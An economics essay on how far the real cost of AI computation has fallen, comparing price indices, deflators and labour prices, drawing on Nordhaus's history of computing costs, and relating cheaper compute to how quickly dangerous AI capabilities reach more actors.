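# The real cost decline of AI compute and the spread of dangerous capabilities

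## What is being measured, and why does it matter who can afford it?

The price of artificial intelligence (AI) depends heavily on the price of computation, because AI models take enormous amounts of computation both to build and to use. The price of a given level of ability has fallen steeply. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's model o3 cost about $0.30 a question in 2025 to reach a certain score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level science, and that the company's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score in 2026 for $0.0004 a question.

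Cheaper exam answers are mostly good news. But everything else a model can do also gets cheaper, and that includes, or may come to include, helping people attack computer systems or design biological weapons. How large is the fall in price after adjusting for inflation and changes in earnings? And what does it imply about who can obtain an AI system capable of helping with serious harm?

Published figures for the fall differ by large factors, mostly because they measure different things, so the terms need some care.

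### Operations, tokens and rates of change

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about 10^20, a hundred thousand times fewer.

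Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is the computation that runs it. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes training as a one-time cost to the developer and inference as a running cost that grows with use. This difference matters for access because someone who obtains a finished model pays only to run it, while someone building a capable model from scratch must pay to train it.

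Companies measure inference in tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. They quote prices per million tokens and normally charge more for text the model produces than for text the user sends.

All of these are nominal prices, in the dollars of the day. A real price is adjusted for inflation. If a chip costs $1,000 two years in a row while prices in general rise by 3%, its real price has fallen by about 3%.

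There are also three common ways to state how fast a price falls. If something costs $10 one year and $6 the next, its price has fallen by 40%, or 1.67-fold (10 divided by 6), or at a log rate of 0.51 a year (the natural logarithm of 1.67). Log rates have the advantage that they can be added across years. Two such years give 1.02, whereas two falls of 40% make a fall of 64%, not 80%. Percentages also make large falls look more alike than they are. A 99% drop sounds only slightly bigger than a 90% drop, but it leaves the price ten times lower.

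### From money to harm

A dangerous capability is an AI system's ability that could materially help someone cause serious harm. Pilz, Heim and Brown give the examples of exploiting weaknesses in computer security, designing biological weapons and evading human control. Diffusion is the growth in the number of actors who can obtain and use such a capability. Its speed matters because defences take time to build. Pilz and colleagues argue that how well a society can protect itself depends on how long a harmful capability takes to reach malicious or careless users after the biggest developers discover it.

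A falling price shortens that interval only in so far as money was the obstacle. Between a sum of money and an act of harm there are four links:

1. Dollars buy operations. The buyer pays for chips, or for time on somebody else's chips.
2. Operations buy model performance, meaning a score on some test. Better algorithms get the same score from fewer operations.
3. Performance does part of a harmful task.
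4. The task also needs skill, materials and access, which the model may not supply.

Pilz and colleagues build a formal model of how much computation money buys and how that computation affects performance. They distinguish performance from capability. Performance is a measured quantity, such as the share of test items a model gets right, and it tends to improve smoothly. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems, and it can appear abruptly at a level of performance that nobody predicted. An index built on test scores may therefore decline smoothly even during the month when a model first becomes useful to an attacker.

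Each step up to the performance of a task has something like a price index. For operations, the market-data firm Silicon Data publishes indices of the hourly cost of renting two Nvidia processors, the H100 and the newer B200. The exchange operator CME Group (2026) has announced plans for futures contracts based on these indices.

Researchers measure the cost of performance by fixing a score and tracking how much it costs to reach. For training, that might be the cost of teaching a model to label photographs with 93% accuracy. For inference, Roodman and Bye report the lowest cost, at each date, of reaching a given score on a test. Both costs are in dollars, so they already include the price of operations. When one of them falls, we can't tell from the cost alone whether chips became cheaper or algorithms became better, and multiplying the decline by a fall in chip prices would count that fall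 twice.

For tasks, the measure is the cost of a success. *Token Arena* (2026), a project that compares AI services on cost and energy use, defines the dollar cost of a correct answer as

C = p × T / A

where p is the price per token, T is the number of tokens the model uses on the problem and A is the share of problems it gets right. Suppose one model charges $1 per million tokens, uses 20,000 tokens a problem and succeeds 80% of the time. A correct answer costs 2.5 cents. A rival charges half as much per token, but it rambles on for 60,000 tokens and succeeds 75% of the time, so a correct answer from it costs 4 cents. The model with the cheaper tokens is the more expensive one to use.

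If a model never succeeds at a dangerous task, A is zero and the cost is infinite, however cheap the tokens. The first success makes the cost finite, which is a bigger change than any later discount.

*Cost-of-Pass*, a framework for evaluating language models, tracks the lowest such cost over time on tasks that include quantitative problems with known answers. Dividing by A assumes that the user can recognize failures and discard them, which is easy with an answer key. It is much harder for an amateur following unfamiliar technical advice, who may lose months to a confidently stated mistake. The true cost of success for that user could be far higher than the formula gives.

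No comparable index covers skill, materials and access. A model that writes flawless laboratory instructions does not supply a laboratory or people who have done the work before, and cheaper instructions do not reduce those other costs. *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, similarly argues that what countries gain from cheap AI will depend on their institutions, infrastructure and human skill. The article is about productivity and is not evidence about weapons, but the same logic applies.

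Lack of expertise can become less of a barrier as models improve, because people can pay by the token for some work that once required an expert. The effect will differ by field, since an attack on a computer network needs few physical materials, while a biological weapon needs many.

Most of the confusion about falling AI prices comes from quoting one of these indices as if it were another. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) shows how much they can differ within a single dataset. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average posted price per token of the models Zhu follows rose slightly. Over the same period, the price per token at a constant level of capability fell, because newer models were so much better. Zhu has too little data to establish a decline in the price per completed task.

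Some published comparisons hold nothing constant. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) takes its headline fall from the $60 per million tokens of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to the $0.10 of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. GPT-3 was OpenAI's best model in its day, and Flash belongs to Google's cheaper line, while also being far more able than GPT-3. So the comparison tracks neither the best model on sale nor a fixed ability. (On the second count it understates the fall, as the paper itself points out.)

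The choice of index affects how long we expect a capability to stay out of a group's reach. Suppose a capability costs a hundred times what a group can pay, and price is the only obstacle. If the price falls by 40% a year, the group can afford it in about nine years. If the price falls 13-fold a year, it can do so in under two. A government that planned its defences around the wrong index could therefore be wrong by about seven years.

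### Three prices that move differently

The cost of AI compute can refer to the price of a chip (or an hour of its use), the price of a token from the best model on sale, or the price of a fixed level of ability. These prices moved in different directions in 2026.

Renting AI chips became more expensive. One-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which draws on a monthly survey of buyers and sellers. Later in the year, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that even the A100, a chip about six years old, cost more to rent than it had in January. A given chip does the same amount of arithmetic per hour as before, so a higher rent raises the cost of each operation on that chip. But newer chips do more per hour, so the lowest available cost per operation can keep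 falling even while the rent on every existing chip rises.

On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the prices of two of its GPT-5.6 models but left GPT-5.6 Sol, then its top model, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that the cuts came only three weeks after the models launched and that OpenAI attributed them to more efficient serving systems. OpenAI also introduced a fast mode for Sol at twice the price, "with no change in intelligence". A flat price at the top is compatible with very rapid progress, because each new flagship tends to do more than the one it replaces, but it does mean that someone who always wants the best model should not expect the token price to fall much.

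The price of a fixed level of ability fell on the same day. Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, dropped to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes a comparison that equates Luna with GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship in March, which was priced at $2.50 and $15. If the two are equal, a buyer content with March's standard of work could pay about 8% as much per token by the end of July. Only buyers who switched from GPT-5.4 got this saving.

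A subsidised price lets buyers afford a capability just as a low production cost would, at least until the subsidy stops. Sceptics sometimes object that AI companies sell below cost, so we can learn little about the technology from falling prices. That is a fair concern about the economics of the industry, but it matters less for diffusion.

Which of these prices matters depends on who is paying and how they get their AI. Training a new model requires buying or renting chips on a large scale, so chip prices matter a lot. Customers of a developer's online service pay by the token, and Pilz and colleagues note that the developer keeps control of the interaction and can build in safeguards against misuse. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its users don't have to pay for the training, and its developer can no longer supervise how they use it.

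Such models do not necessarily need a data centre either. The research organisation Epoch AI reported in a review of its 2025 findings that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the most advanced models by a year or less on several measures. Someone using one of these open models pays for a graphics card and some electricity, so the price of renting an H100 is nearly irrelevant to them. The price of the newest flagship matters only for tasks the open model still cannot do.

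## Which deflator turns a dollar price into a real one?

A graphics card that can run an open-weight model might cost $1,000. For a buyer who earns $25 an hour, that is 40 hours of work. It may also be two months of groceries, or $1,000 worth of other goods. Each of these is a real price because it measures what the buyer gives up to get the card. Over one year, all three fall at almost the same rate. Over a working lifetime, they can differ by a factor of nearly two, because wages, grocery prices and the general price level rise at different rates.

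Economists convert a nominal price to a real one by dividing it by a deflator, an index that equals 1 in some base year. A real price measures what the buyer gives up, and the choice of deflator determines which sacrifice is measured.

### Goods in general, workers' goods and work itself

A money deflator tracks prices in general, so a price adjusted by it reflects how much of everything else the buyer gives up. Three are common in the United States. The consumer price index (CPI) tracks what urban households pay for a basket of goods and services. The personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index also includes spending on households' behalf, such as medical care covered by an employer's insurance. The GDP deflator covers everything the country produces, including machinery and government services, but excludes imports. *Deflating Intangible Investment* (Nakamura, 2021), a preliminary paper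 on measuring research spending, notes that the PCE index or the GDP deflator captures the opportunity cost of the resources used in research. The same reasoning applies to a company or government buying chips, since it could have spent the money on almost anything else.

A wage-goods deflator is narrower and tracks the price of what workers buy, such as bread and rent, but not luxuries such as yachts. The term "wage-goods" is best known from Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), where he credits it to Arthur Pigou and explains it as "goods upon the price of which the utility of the money-wage depends".

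Pigou (1933), in *The Theory of Unemployment*, treats a unit of wage-goods as a packet containing goods in the proportions a group of workers buys them. A bachelor and a man with a family need different packets even on the same pay. Pigou says the practical shortcut of his day was to take a typical worker's budget from an arbitrary year and track its cost over time. In Britain, that meant using the Ministry of Labour's cost-of-living index. The nearest American equivalent today is the CPI-W, which weights prices by the spending of wage earners' and clerical workers' households.

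The idea of wage-goods is older than the term. Adam Smith measured a labourer's pay by the necessaries and conveniences it would buy in *Of the Real and Nominal Price of Commodities*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). *Pigou's Wage-Good Method* (1979) describes the division of goods into wage-goods and all others as a device of classical economics, and suggests the label "Neo-Ricardian" for Pigou's theory.

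The labour price is the dollar price divided by the hourly wage, which gives the hours of work needed to buy a thing. This was Smith's main idea in that chapter. The real price of anything, he wrote, is "the toil and trouble of acquiring it". Economists now usually use "real price" to mean a price adjusted by a money deflator, so the phrase can refer to different quantities in old and new texts. Keynes used the labour price too. He took an hour of ordinary labour as his unit of employment, called its money wage the wage-unit, and marked sums of money he had divided by it with a small *w*.

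A price "deflated by wages" sometimes means a price divided by workers' cost of living and sometimes a price divided by their pay. Keynes' terms, wage-goods and wage-unit, are also easy to confuse. The wage-goods price of a graphics card is the amount of ordinary consumption a worker gives up for it, while the labour price is the time they must work for it. If an hour of work buys more consumption every year, the card's price falls faster in hours of work than in consumption.

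### The arithmetic

The basic formula is

real price = nominal price / index

and in log rates this becomes an addition:

yearly real decline = yearly nominal decline + yearly growth of the index

Let P be the price of some amount of computation, G the price of the wage-goods packet and W the hourly wage. Then

ln(P/W) = ln(P/G) − ln(W/G)

The last term is the log of the real wage, so the labour price falls faster than the wage-goods price by exactly the growth in real wages. If real wages shrink, the labour price falls more slowly than the wage-goods price. This happened in the United States in 2022, when consumer prices rose faster than pay.

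Suppose the nominal price falls by 30% a year, prices in general rise by 3% and wages rise by 4%.

| Divisor | Yearly log decline | Fall over 5 years | Deflator's own contribution over 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal price) | 0.357 | 5.9-fold | none |
| General prices | 0.386 | 6.9-fold | 5.9-fold |
| Wages | 0.396 | 7.2-fold | 10.5-fold |

If the cost of the workers' basket also rises by 3% a year, the wage-goods price of compute falls 6.9-fold over the five years. The labour price falls further, by 7.2-fold, because real wages grow by about 1% a year. If rents push the cost of the basket up by 4% a year instead, real wages don't grow and the wage-goods price also falls 7.2-fold.

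After sixty years at these rates, the nominal price would be about two billion times lower, so even the factor of 10.5 is a modest correction, though large enough to change a headline figure. The deflator hardly matters for the fastest declines in AI prices. A 13-fold fall in a year is a log rate of 2.56, and 3% inflation adds only 0.03 to it.

Smith noticed that the best measure of value depends on the length of the comparison. A law from the reign of Elizabeth I required colleges to reserve a third of the rent on their leases in corn, payable in kind or at the current market price. By Smith's day that third brought in nearly twice as much as the two-thirds fixed in money, so the money rent had lost almost three-quarters of its value against corn. Over centuries, corn held its value much better than silver. But the price of corn could double from one year to the next, so Smith preferred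 silver for short comparisons. Wage-goods indices have a milder form of the same problem. Food and fuel weigh heavily in workers' budgets, so a bad harvest or an oil shock can move the index a lot in one year, which makes that year's change a poor guide to the trend.

### What official indices missed about light

Any price index has to deal with new products. Tim Harford's BBC article *Why the falling cost of light matters* gives the example of a journey from Lisbon to Luanda, which once took months by sail, later took a few days by steamship and now takes a few hours by air. A statistician could track the ship fare and switch to the air fare once most people fly. If the air fare is twice as high, the index shows the journey doubling in price, although travellers are willingly paying more for a much faster trip.

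Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, measured how large such errors can become. He chose artificial light because the service does not change. A lumen-hour is the light that a one-lumen source gives off in an hour, and it is the same whether it comes from a wood fire or a fluorescent tube. Harford describes how Nordhaus burned 9 kg of wood, which lasted three hours, and recorded the firelight with a Minolta light meter. Nordhaus then bought a Roman oil lamp, filled it with sesame oil and measured its light too. An eggcup of oil burned all day and gave a brighter, steadier light than the fire.

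From such efficiencies and from historical prices and wages, Nordhaus estimated how long people had to work for 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly what one modern bulb gives off in 54 minutes. Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* lists the results:

- 58 hours in the Paleolithic, mostly spent gathering wood
- 5.4 hours in 1800
- 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes, in 1900
- 0.00012 hours, or under half a second, in 1992

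Between 1800 and 1992 the labour price of light fell 45,000-fold, a log rate of about 0.056 a year. The rate rose from about 0.032 in the nineteenth century to 0.082 in the twentieth. Averages over very long periods hide this acceleration. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) reports an average of 0.2% a year over 6,000 years.

Conventional price indices missed most of the fall in the price of light. Nordhaus found that they overstated the growth in that price since the start of the nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600. That is an error of less than 4% a year over 192 years, which would be easy to overlook in any single year. Dividing the 45,000-fold fall by those factors leaves a fall of about 28- to 50-fold, which is roughly what someone would have found by comparing the conventional price of light with wages.

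According to *Seven centuries of energy services*, a history of lighting in the United Kingdom, light in 2000 cost less than one three-thousandth of what it did in 1800, while GDP per head was 15 times higher. If that cost is adjusted for inflation and earnings rose as fast as GDP per head, the labour price of light fell at least 45,000-fold. The match with Nordhaus's result is partly luck, since GDP per head is not an hourly wage, but it suggests that his result is not peculiar to American data.

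This kind of error can distort the measured fall in the price of computation in two opposite ways. If an index of computer prices treats a new machine as equivalent to the old one, it misses the improvement and understates the fall. But the money deflator also covers light, medicine, telephones and many other things that have improved. If it misses those improvements, it overstates inflation and therefore the real fall in the price of computation. Suppose true inflation in the example above was 2% a year and the official figure was 3%. Over sixty years, the deflator should have contributed a factor of 3.3 to the measured real fall, but analysts who used the official index would have reported 5.9.

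Labour prices avoid the second error because wages can be looked up without measuring the quality of goods such as light bulbs. This is a strong reason to prefer them for comparisons over long periods. Nordhaus concluded that official figures may have significantly understated real wage growth since the Industrial Revolution because they depend on a price index.

Better statistics would not fully solve the problem of choosing a deflator. Pigou considers a worker whose pay now buys 10% less of the basket of goods he used to buy and 12% less of the basket he buys now. The real wage has fallen by between 10% and 12%, but Pigou refuses to choose a figure within that range because he thinks no fact makes one of them correct. In the British lighting data, people used 6,500 times as much light per head in 2000 as in 1800, so no single basket could describe both years. Keynes likened comparisons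 of the general price level to the claim that Queen Victoria was a better queen but not a happier woman than Queen Elizabeth. He thought such claims were meaningful but could not support exact calculation. For the same reason, the second digit of a real price comparison across a century is not reliable enough for exact calculation.

Statisticians still struggle to account for changes in quality. Nakamura reports that the official US price of research and development rose by 1.9% a year from 2006 to 2018, slightly faster than the 1.7% for GDP as a whole. By this measure, research became more expensive in real terms. Since no two research projects are alike, statisticians generally estimate the price of research from the prices of inputs such as labour and materials, with an adjustment for productivity in the wider economy. The input prices can also be wrong. For example, the cost of sequencing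 DNA has fallen faster than the historical rate of progress in chips, and Nakamura argues that existing deflators generally miss price drops of this kind.

### Cheap goods, expensive services

Money deflators average prices that change in very different ways. The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that a string quartet still needs four players and takes as long to perform as it ever did, yet musicians' pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere. Services that need a fixed amount of labour therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease.

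Suppose half of all spending goes on goods that need 2% less labour each year, and half on services that need a constant amount of labour. If wages rise by 4% a year, goods prices rise by about 2%, service prices by 4% and the overall index by about 3%, as in the worked example. Over five years, computation gets 6.6 times cheaper relative to goods and 7.2 times cheaper relative to services. The labour price of computation also falls by a factor of 7.2, because the prices of these services rise as fast as wages.

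If most of a project's other costs are salaries, the share of its budget spent on a fixed amount of computation falls faster than the CPI-adjusted price of that computation.

### Whose wage?

Pricing computation in labour requires choosing a wage. Poleg, in *The Price of Compute Collapsed. The Price of Labor Didn't*, uses the US Employment Cost Index, which covers the pay and benefits of civilian workers. He plots it beside the price of computation on the most cost-effective hardware released to date, setting both series to 100 in 2010. Dividing the hardware series by the wage series would give a labour price index for computation. Poleg warns that a unit of computation and a unit of labour do not perform equivalent tasks, so the gap between the lines does not measure whether a machine can replace a worker. Likewise, the ratio would measure how many hours someone must work to buy a given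 amount of computation, not how many hours of human work that computation can do.

The $1,000 graphics card takes 40 hours of work to buy at $25 an hour and 10 hours at $100. Smith observed that an hour in a trade that took ten years to learn may contain more labour than a month of ordinary work, and that only market bargaining sets a rate between them. Keynes weighted workers by their pay, so that an hour at double the ordinary rate counts as two. He acknowledged that this works only while relative pay is fairly stable.

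If the ratio between two wages is stable, choosing one over the other changes the level of the labour price but not its rate of decline. Assuming a stable ratio is risky over long periods. If pay grows by 3% a year in one occupation and 5% in another, wage growth alone reduces the labour price over sixty years by a factor of 5.9 for the first group and 18.7 for the second.

### Buyers who earn in another currency

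Many potential users of AI live in poorer countries and buy chips or tokens at prices set in dollars. Their labour price is

P × E / W

where P is the dollar price, E is the number of units of local currency per dollar and W is the local hourly wage. An American on $30 an hour works 33 hours for the $1,000 card. Someone whose pay is worth $2 an hour at the market exchange rate works 500 hours, fifteen times as long. If the dollar price falls by 30% a year and the local wage stays at $2, it takes nearly eight years before the card costs that worker 33 hours.

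Exchange rates can also change the speed of the decline. Suppose local wages rise by 8% a year while the dollar becomes 10% more expensive in local currency. The labour price then falls 5.4-fold in five years, which is less than the fall in the nominal dollar price and much less than the 7.2-fold fall for the American worker. With the same wage growth and a steady currency, it falls 8.7-fold. A currency crisis can reverse the decline for a while. If the dollar doubles in local currency during a year when the dollar price falls by 30%, the local-currency price rises by 40%.

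International comparisons often use purchasing-power parity (PPP), the exchange rate at which the same basket of goods would cost the same in two countries. Rent and haircuts are cheap in poor countries, so incomes there look higher at PPP than at the market rate. If local prices are a third of American ones, the worker on $2 an hour lives about as well as an American on $6. But the worker still has to work 500 hours to buy the $1,000 card, because the seller wants dollars. Dividing $1,000 by the PPP-adjusted wage of $6 would wrongly give 167 hours.

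PPP is useful for valuing what the buyer gives up. At the local prices just assumed, $1,000 would have bought goods that cost $3,000 in America. Smith made much the same point about silver. Half an ounce in Canton might buy more labour and necessities than an ounce in London, so something that sold for half an ounce in Canton could have a higher real price than something that sold for an ounce in London. A merchant trading between the two cities, however, needed to consider only the silver. Similarly, companies that sell AI services at one dollar price worldwide need to consider only the dollars, while their customers give up what those dollars would have bought locally. Costs that the user pays locally, such as electricity or a technician's time, should be counted at local prices.

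### Time prices and the objection to them

Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley have written extensively about labour prices, which they call time prices, most fully in their 2022 book *Superabundance*. They divide the money price of a good by hourly income and often invert the result to show a gain in "abundance". Pooley does this for AI in Human Progress' *AI Just Got 90 to 99.99 Percent Cheaper* (2025), where a 95% fall in cost becomes a 1,900% increase in abundance. Both figures mean that the buyer gets twenty units for the former price of one, but the second sounds more dramatic because a percentage increase has no upper limit.

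The article gives costs in dollars and does not divide them by wages, but this makes little difference over four years. It reports that the cost of training a system to recognize images fell 242-fold, from $1,112.64 in 2017 to $4.59 in 2021. If wages had grown by 4% a year, the time price would have fallen 284-fold, and the yearly log rate of decline would have been 1.41 instead of 1.37.

The main objection to time prices is that a wage is a price too. This objection goes back to the early readers of Smith, one of whom, quoted on a UCLA economics site, thought labour's price looked like the price of any other commodity. If so, a time price can fall either because the product has become easier to make or because workers earn more. When real wages grow by 1% a year, a product whose price only keeps up with inflation becomes 1.8 times more "abundant" over sixty years, without any improvement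 in how people make it.

Smith granted that labour seems to vary in price to an employer, but replied that a worker always gives up the same ease and liberty for an hour of work. This is a weak argument for labour as a universal measure of value, since some hours are much more unpleasant than others, but it is a good reason to use labour prices when asking what workers can afford. A worker whose pay has risen can buy the graphics card with fewer hours of work, whatever caused the rise. A money deflator is better for studying progress in chip-making, because general wage growth lowers labour prices even when chips have not improved.

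Average time prices are also a poor guide to costs for people whose pay has stagnated, and a worse one for organisations. A company that trains a large model with investors' money, rather than out of an hourly wage, cares what else that money could buy, including engineers' time. A money deflator or those engineers' wage is therefore a better guide.

The price of computation has fallen so much over the past century that the choice of deflator barely matters. Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, gives a single range for the gain, whether it is measured in constant dollars or in units of labour.

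## How far has the price of computation fallen since the nineteenth century?

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimates that the cost of computation fell about 7 trillion-fold in constant dollars and 73 trillion-fold in hours of work between 1850 and 2006. The estimate compares clerks doing arithmetic by hand with personal computers. Clerks still did nearly all arithmetic by hand in the 1870s, when companies began to sell calculating machines and fewer than 1,000 of the machines existed. The paper is the published version of Nordhaus's 2002 working paper, with a revised scale and 253 devices instead of 187.

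### Clerks and computers on one scale

One unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Everything else is a multiple of that. The difficulty is that no single task suits every device. Early machines could only add, while modern ones simulate car crashes. Nordhaus therefore used different measures for different periods and linked them into a chain:

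- For machines built before about 1944, he used the time they took to add. Burroughs, a maker of adding machines, reported in 1909 that a clerk needed nine minutes to add and list a column by hand and a minute and a half with its machine.
- For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, he used formulas that combine the speed of arithmetic with the size of the memory and the length of the numbers the machine handles. One, by the computer scientist Hans Moravec, assumes seven additions for every multiplication. Another, by Kenneth Knight of RAND, also counts the time spent on input and output.
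- For later machines he used benchmarks, which are suites of realistic programs. The SPEC suite of 2000 included file compression, chess and the recognition of faces.

On this scale, the VAX 11-780, a late-1970s computer that engineers adopted as a reference, has the computing power of about 150 million clerks.

Small errors at each link of a chain like this can compound. Nordhaus checked the chain by timing a 1.7 GHz Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, which took 315 and 60 seconds respectively. By Moravec's formula, those times made the computer 470 billion times as powerful as a clerk, compared with 410 billion by the chain. The two estimates therefore agree well for plain arithmetic.

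The early data are much weaker. Nordhaus found information on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considers only 12 of them reasonably reliable, and estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three. Speed also depended on the operator. At a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion added 50 numbers in 75 seconds on average, while the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan took 120. The champion was about four and a half times as fast as a person with a pencil, but someone who had just passed the lowest abacus licence was only about 10% faster than the pencil user.

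### What one operation costs

The cost of an operation is

(hourly capital cost + hourly running cost) / operations per hour

Nordhaus calculated a machine's annual capital cost as 10% of its price for interest, after inflation, plus 10% for wear and obsolescence. He assumed 2,000 hours of use a year, so the capital cost of a $1,000 computer is $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour.

Running costs, which include the operator's pay, have varied greatly as a share of the cost of computation. In the data from Nordhaus's 2002 working paper, capital made up 18% of the cost of an operation on a 1905 Burroughs adding machine, and most of the rest was the operator's pay. Capital's share was 96% for the ENIAC, the room-sized electronic computer of 1946, and 37% for a 2002 Dell.

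The cost of computing by hand is mostly wages. A clerk who performs one unit of computation per second needs 278 hours to complete a million units, and Nordhaus values that time at about $460 in 2006 prices. By 2006, a personal computer did the same amount for less than a ten-billionth of a dollar.

He deflated these costs separately by the GDP price index and by the hourly wage. He used wages because they show the price of computation relative to labour, the other main input into calculation, and because a general price index already includes computers, so dividing computer prices by it means dividing them partly by themselves.

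### Why the range is so wide

The paper's abstract puts the improvement since manual computing at a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion. Its detailed results range from about 2 trillion to 73 trillion, mostly because they measure three different things.

| From manual computing to 2006 | Improvement | Log rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.05 trillion-fold | 0.183 |
| Cost in constant dollars | 7.1 trillion-fold | 0.191 |
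| Cost in hours of work | 73 trillion-fold | 0.206 |

The dollar cost of computation improved more than its speed because an hour of a personal computer costs less than an hour of a clerk. The hours of work needed to buy the same computation fell ten times further than the dollar cost because real wages rose about tenfold over the period. Over a century and a half, that is a difference of only about 1.5 percentage points in the annual rate of improvement.

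The working paper covers a shorter period, from a clerk of about 1900 to a computer of 2002. Its abstract gives a single range of 1 trillion to 5 trillion times, but Nordhaus also reports that computation became 600 billion times cheaper relative to other prices and 4.7 trillion times cheaper relative to wages. Over 102 years, those are log rates of about 0.27 and 0.29 a year, higher than in the later paper mainly because the average includes fewer of the slow early years.

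The two papers' totals differ partly because of four more years of progress and partly because the scale changed. In the working paper, a 1.7 GHz Dell has 75 billion times the power of a clerk, while in the published paper a Dell with the same clock speed has 410 billion times, even though the later paper assumes a faster clerk. Nordhaus called the subject "a one-digit science", and a revision of more than fivefold suggests that even the first digit is doubtful. The yearly rates are more reliable, because an error of that size, spread over a century, changes them by less than two percentage points.

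The working paper also lists costs in current dollars, unadjusted for inflation. Between the ENIAC in 1946 and the Dell of 2002, the cost of an operation fell 320 million-fold in current dollars and 2.4 billion-fold in 1996 dollars. Inflation accounts for the 7.5-fold difference.

### The break around 1945

Almost all of the decline in the price of computation came after the Second World War. Before the war, the best machines were 10 to 100 times as fast as a clerk, and they were expensive. Nordhaus fitted a line to the logarithm of the inflation-adjusted cost and let its slope change every ten years from 1945.

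| Period | Real log decline per year | Equivalent yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| 1945–55 | 0.451 | 36% |
| 1955–65 | 0.425 | 35% |
| 1965–75 | 0.363 | 30% |
| 1975–85 | 0.216 | 19% |
| 1985–95 | 0.743 | 52% |
| 1995–2006 | 0.608 | 46% |

The best-fitting date for the break is 1944, although the data don't clearly separate it from the years on either side. The break coincides with the change from mechanical calculators to electronic computers with stored programs. The average since 1850 of 0.19 a year therefore doesn't match the rate either before or after the break.

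The price of computation was falling fast well before 1965, when Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. Vacuum tubes, individual transistors and better designs had already cut the price by more than a third a year for two decades, so cheaper transistors on chips cannot be the whole explanation. The price of computation also fell much faster than that of anything else Nordhaus compared. Relative to wages, electricity became about 6% cheaper a year in the half-century after its introduction, while computing power became 47% cheaper a year in the six decades after the Second World War.

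The pace of decline has also varied a lot since the war, and Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown before the boom of the late 1980s.

### Why official statistics showed a smaller fall

According to the working paper, the official US price index for computers and related equipment fell by 12% a year between 1970 and 2002, without adjustment for inflation. Nordhaus found that the price of computing power fell by 35% a year. Over 32 years, the official rate compounds to a 60-fold fall and Nordhaus's rate to a nearly million-fold fall.

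Some of the gap is justified, because the official index includes printers, terminals and storage devices, whose prices have fallen more slowly. An index of whole computers should also fall more slowly than the price of computation, because a computer's price covers more than computation. Nordhaus notes that in late 2005 an Intel Pentium 4 processor cost $218, while the Dell computer built around it cost $809. The other $591 paid for the disk drive, ports, software, assembly and other items.

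The rest comes from how statisticians deal with new models. A matched-model index follows each product's price from one period to the next. Suppose a chip sells for $300, and a year later its maker launches one that is 50% faster for the same price. If the maker cuts the old chip to $200 to keep it competitive, an index that follows the old chip falls by a third, which is correct. If the maker leaves the old chip at $300 and lets its sales dwindle, the index does not move, although buyers of the new chip pay a third less for each operation.

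The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel found this problem in the market for microprocessors. A matched-model index had worked reasonably well while sellers cut the prices of old chips. Once the list prices of existing chips stopped falling, the index missed most of the decline that a hedonic index showed. A change in how sellers set prices could therefore look like a slowdown in technology.

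Matched-model indexes can also overstate the decline in prices. Nordhaus points out that sellers may overcharge for their fastest models compared with older ones. As that premium shrinks, the index falls faster than the price of performance.

A hedonic index uses regression to estimate what each feature of a computer is worth. In a simple version,

ln(price) = a + b × ln(speed) + c × ln(memory) + d(year)

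The last term measures how the price of a machine with fixed speed and memory changes over time. If *d* drops by 0.3 from one year to the next, such a machine has become 26% cheaper. Gregory Chow, whose work Nordhaus treats as the start of the economics of computers, applied this approach to machines from 1955 to 1965. The features he used were multiplication time, memory size and memory access time.

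Hedonic indices can handle new models, but they depend heavily on the choice of features. One careful study of personal computers, by Ernst Berndt, Zvi Griliches and Neal Rappaport, found that prices fell by an average of between 9.7% and 36.6% a year over 1989–92, depending on the specification. Nordhaus observes that the study's estimated value of speed also changed more than tenfold from one year to another. The US government's regression for desktop computers, designed in 1999, had variables for clock speed, memory, disk size and speakers, but none for how fast the computer ran actual programs.

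Paul Chwelos, who accounted for performance, estimated that desktop computer prices fell by about 35% a year during the 1990s. Nordhaus's estimate for 1990–98 is 41% a year; neither figure is adjusted for inflation. Nordhaus also reports that the official price index for electronic computers fell by 15% a year over 1987–98. The two independent estimates are much closer to each other than to the official figure, which is good evidence that the official index understated the fall in the cost of computing.

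### The slowdown since 2005

In a working paper, Nordhaus calculated that if computing power per dollar kept growing by 80% a year, as it had in the boom years, a machine with the computing capacity of a human brain would cost about $2,000 by 2025. Growth later slowed, at least for conventional processors.

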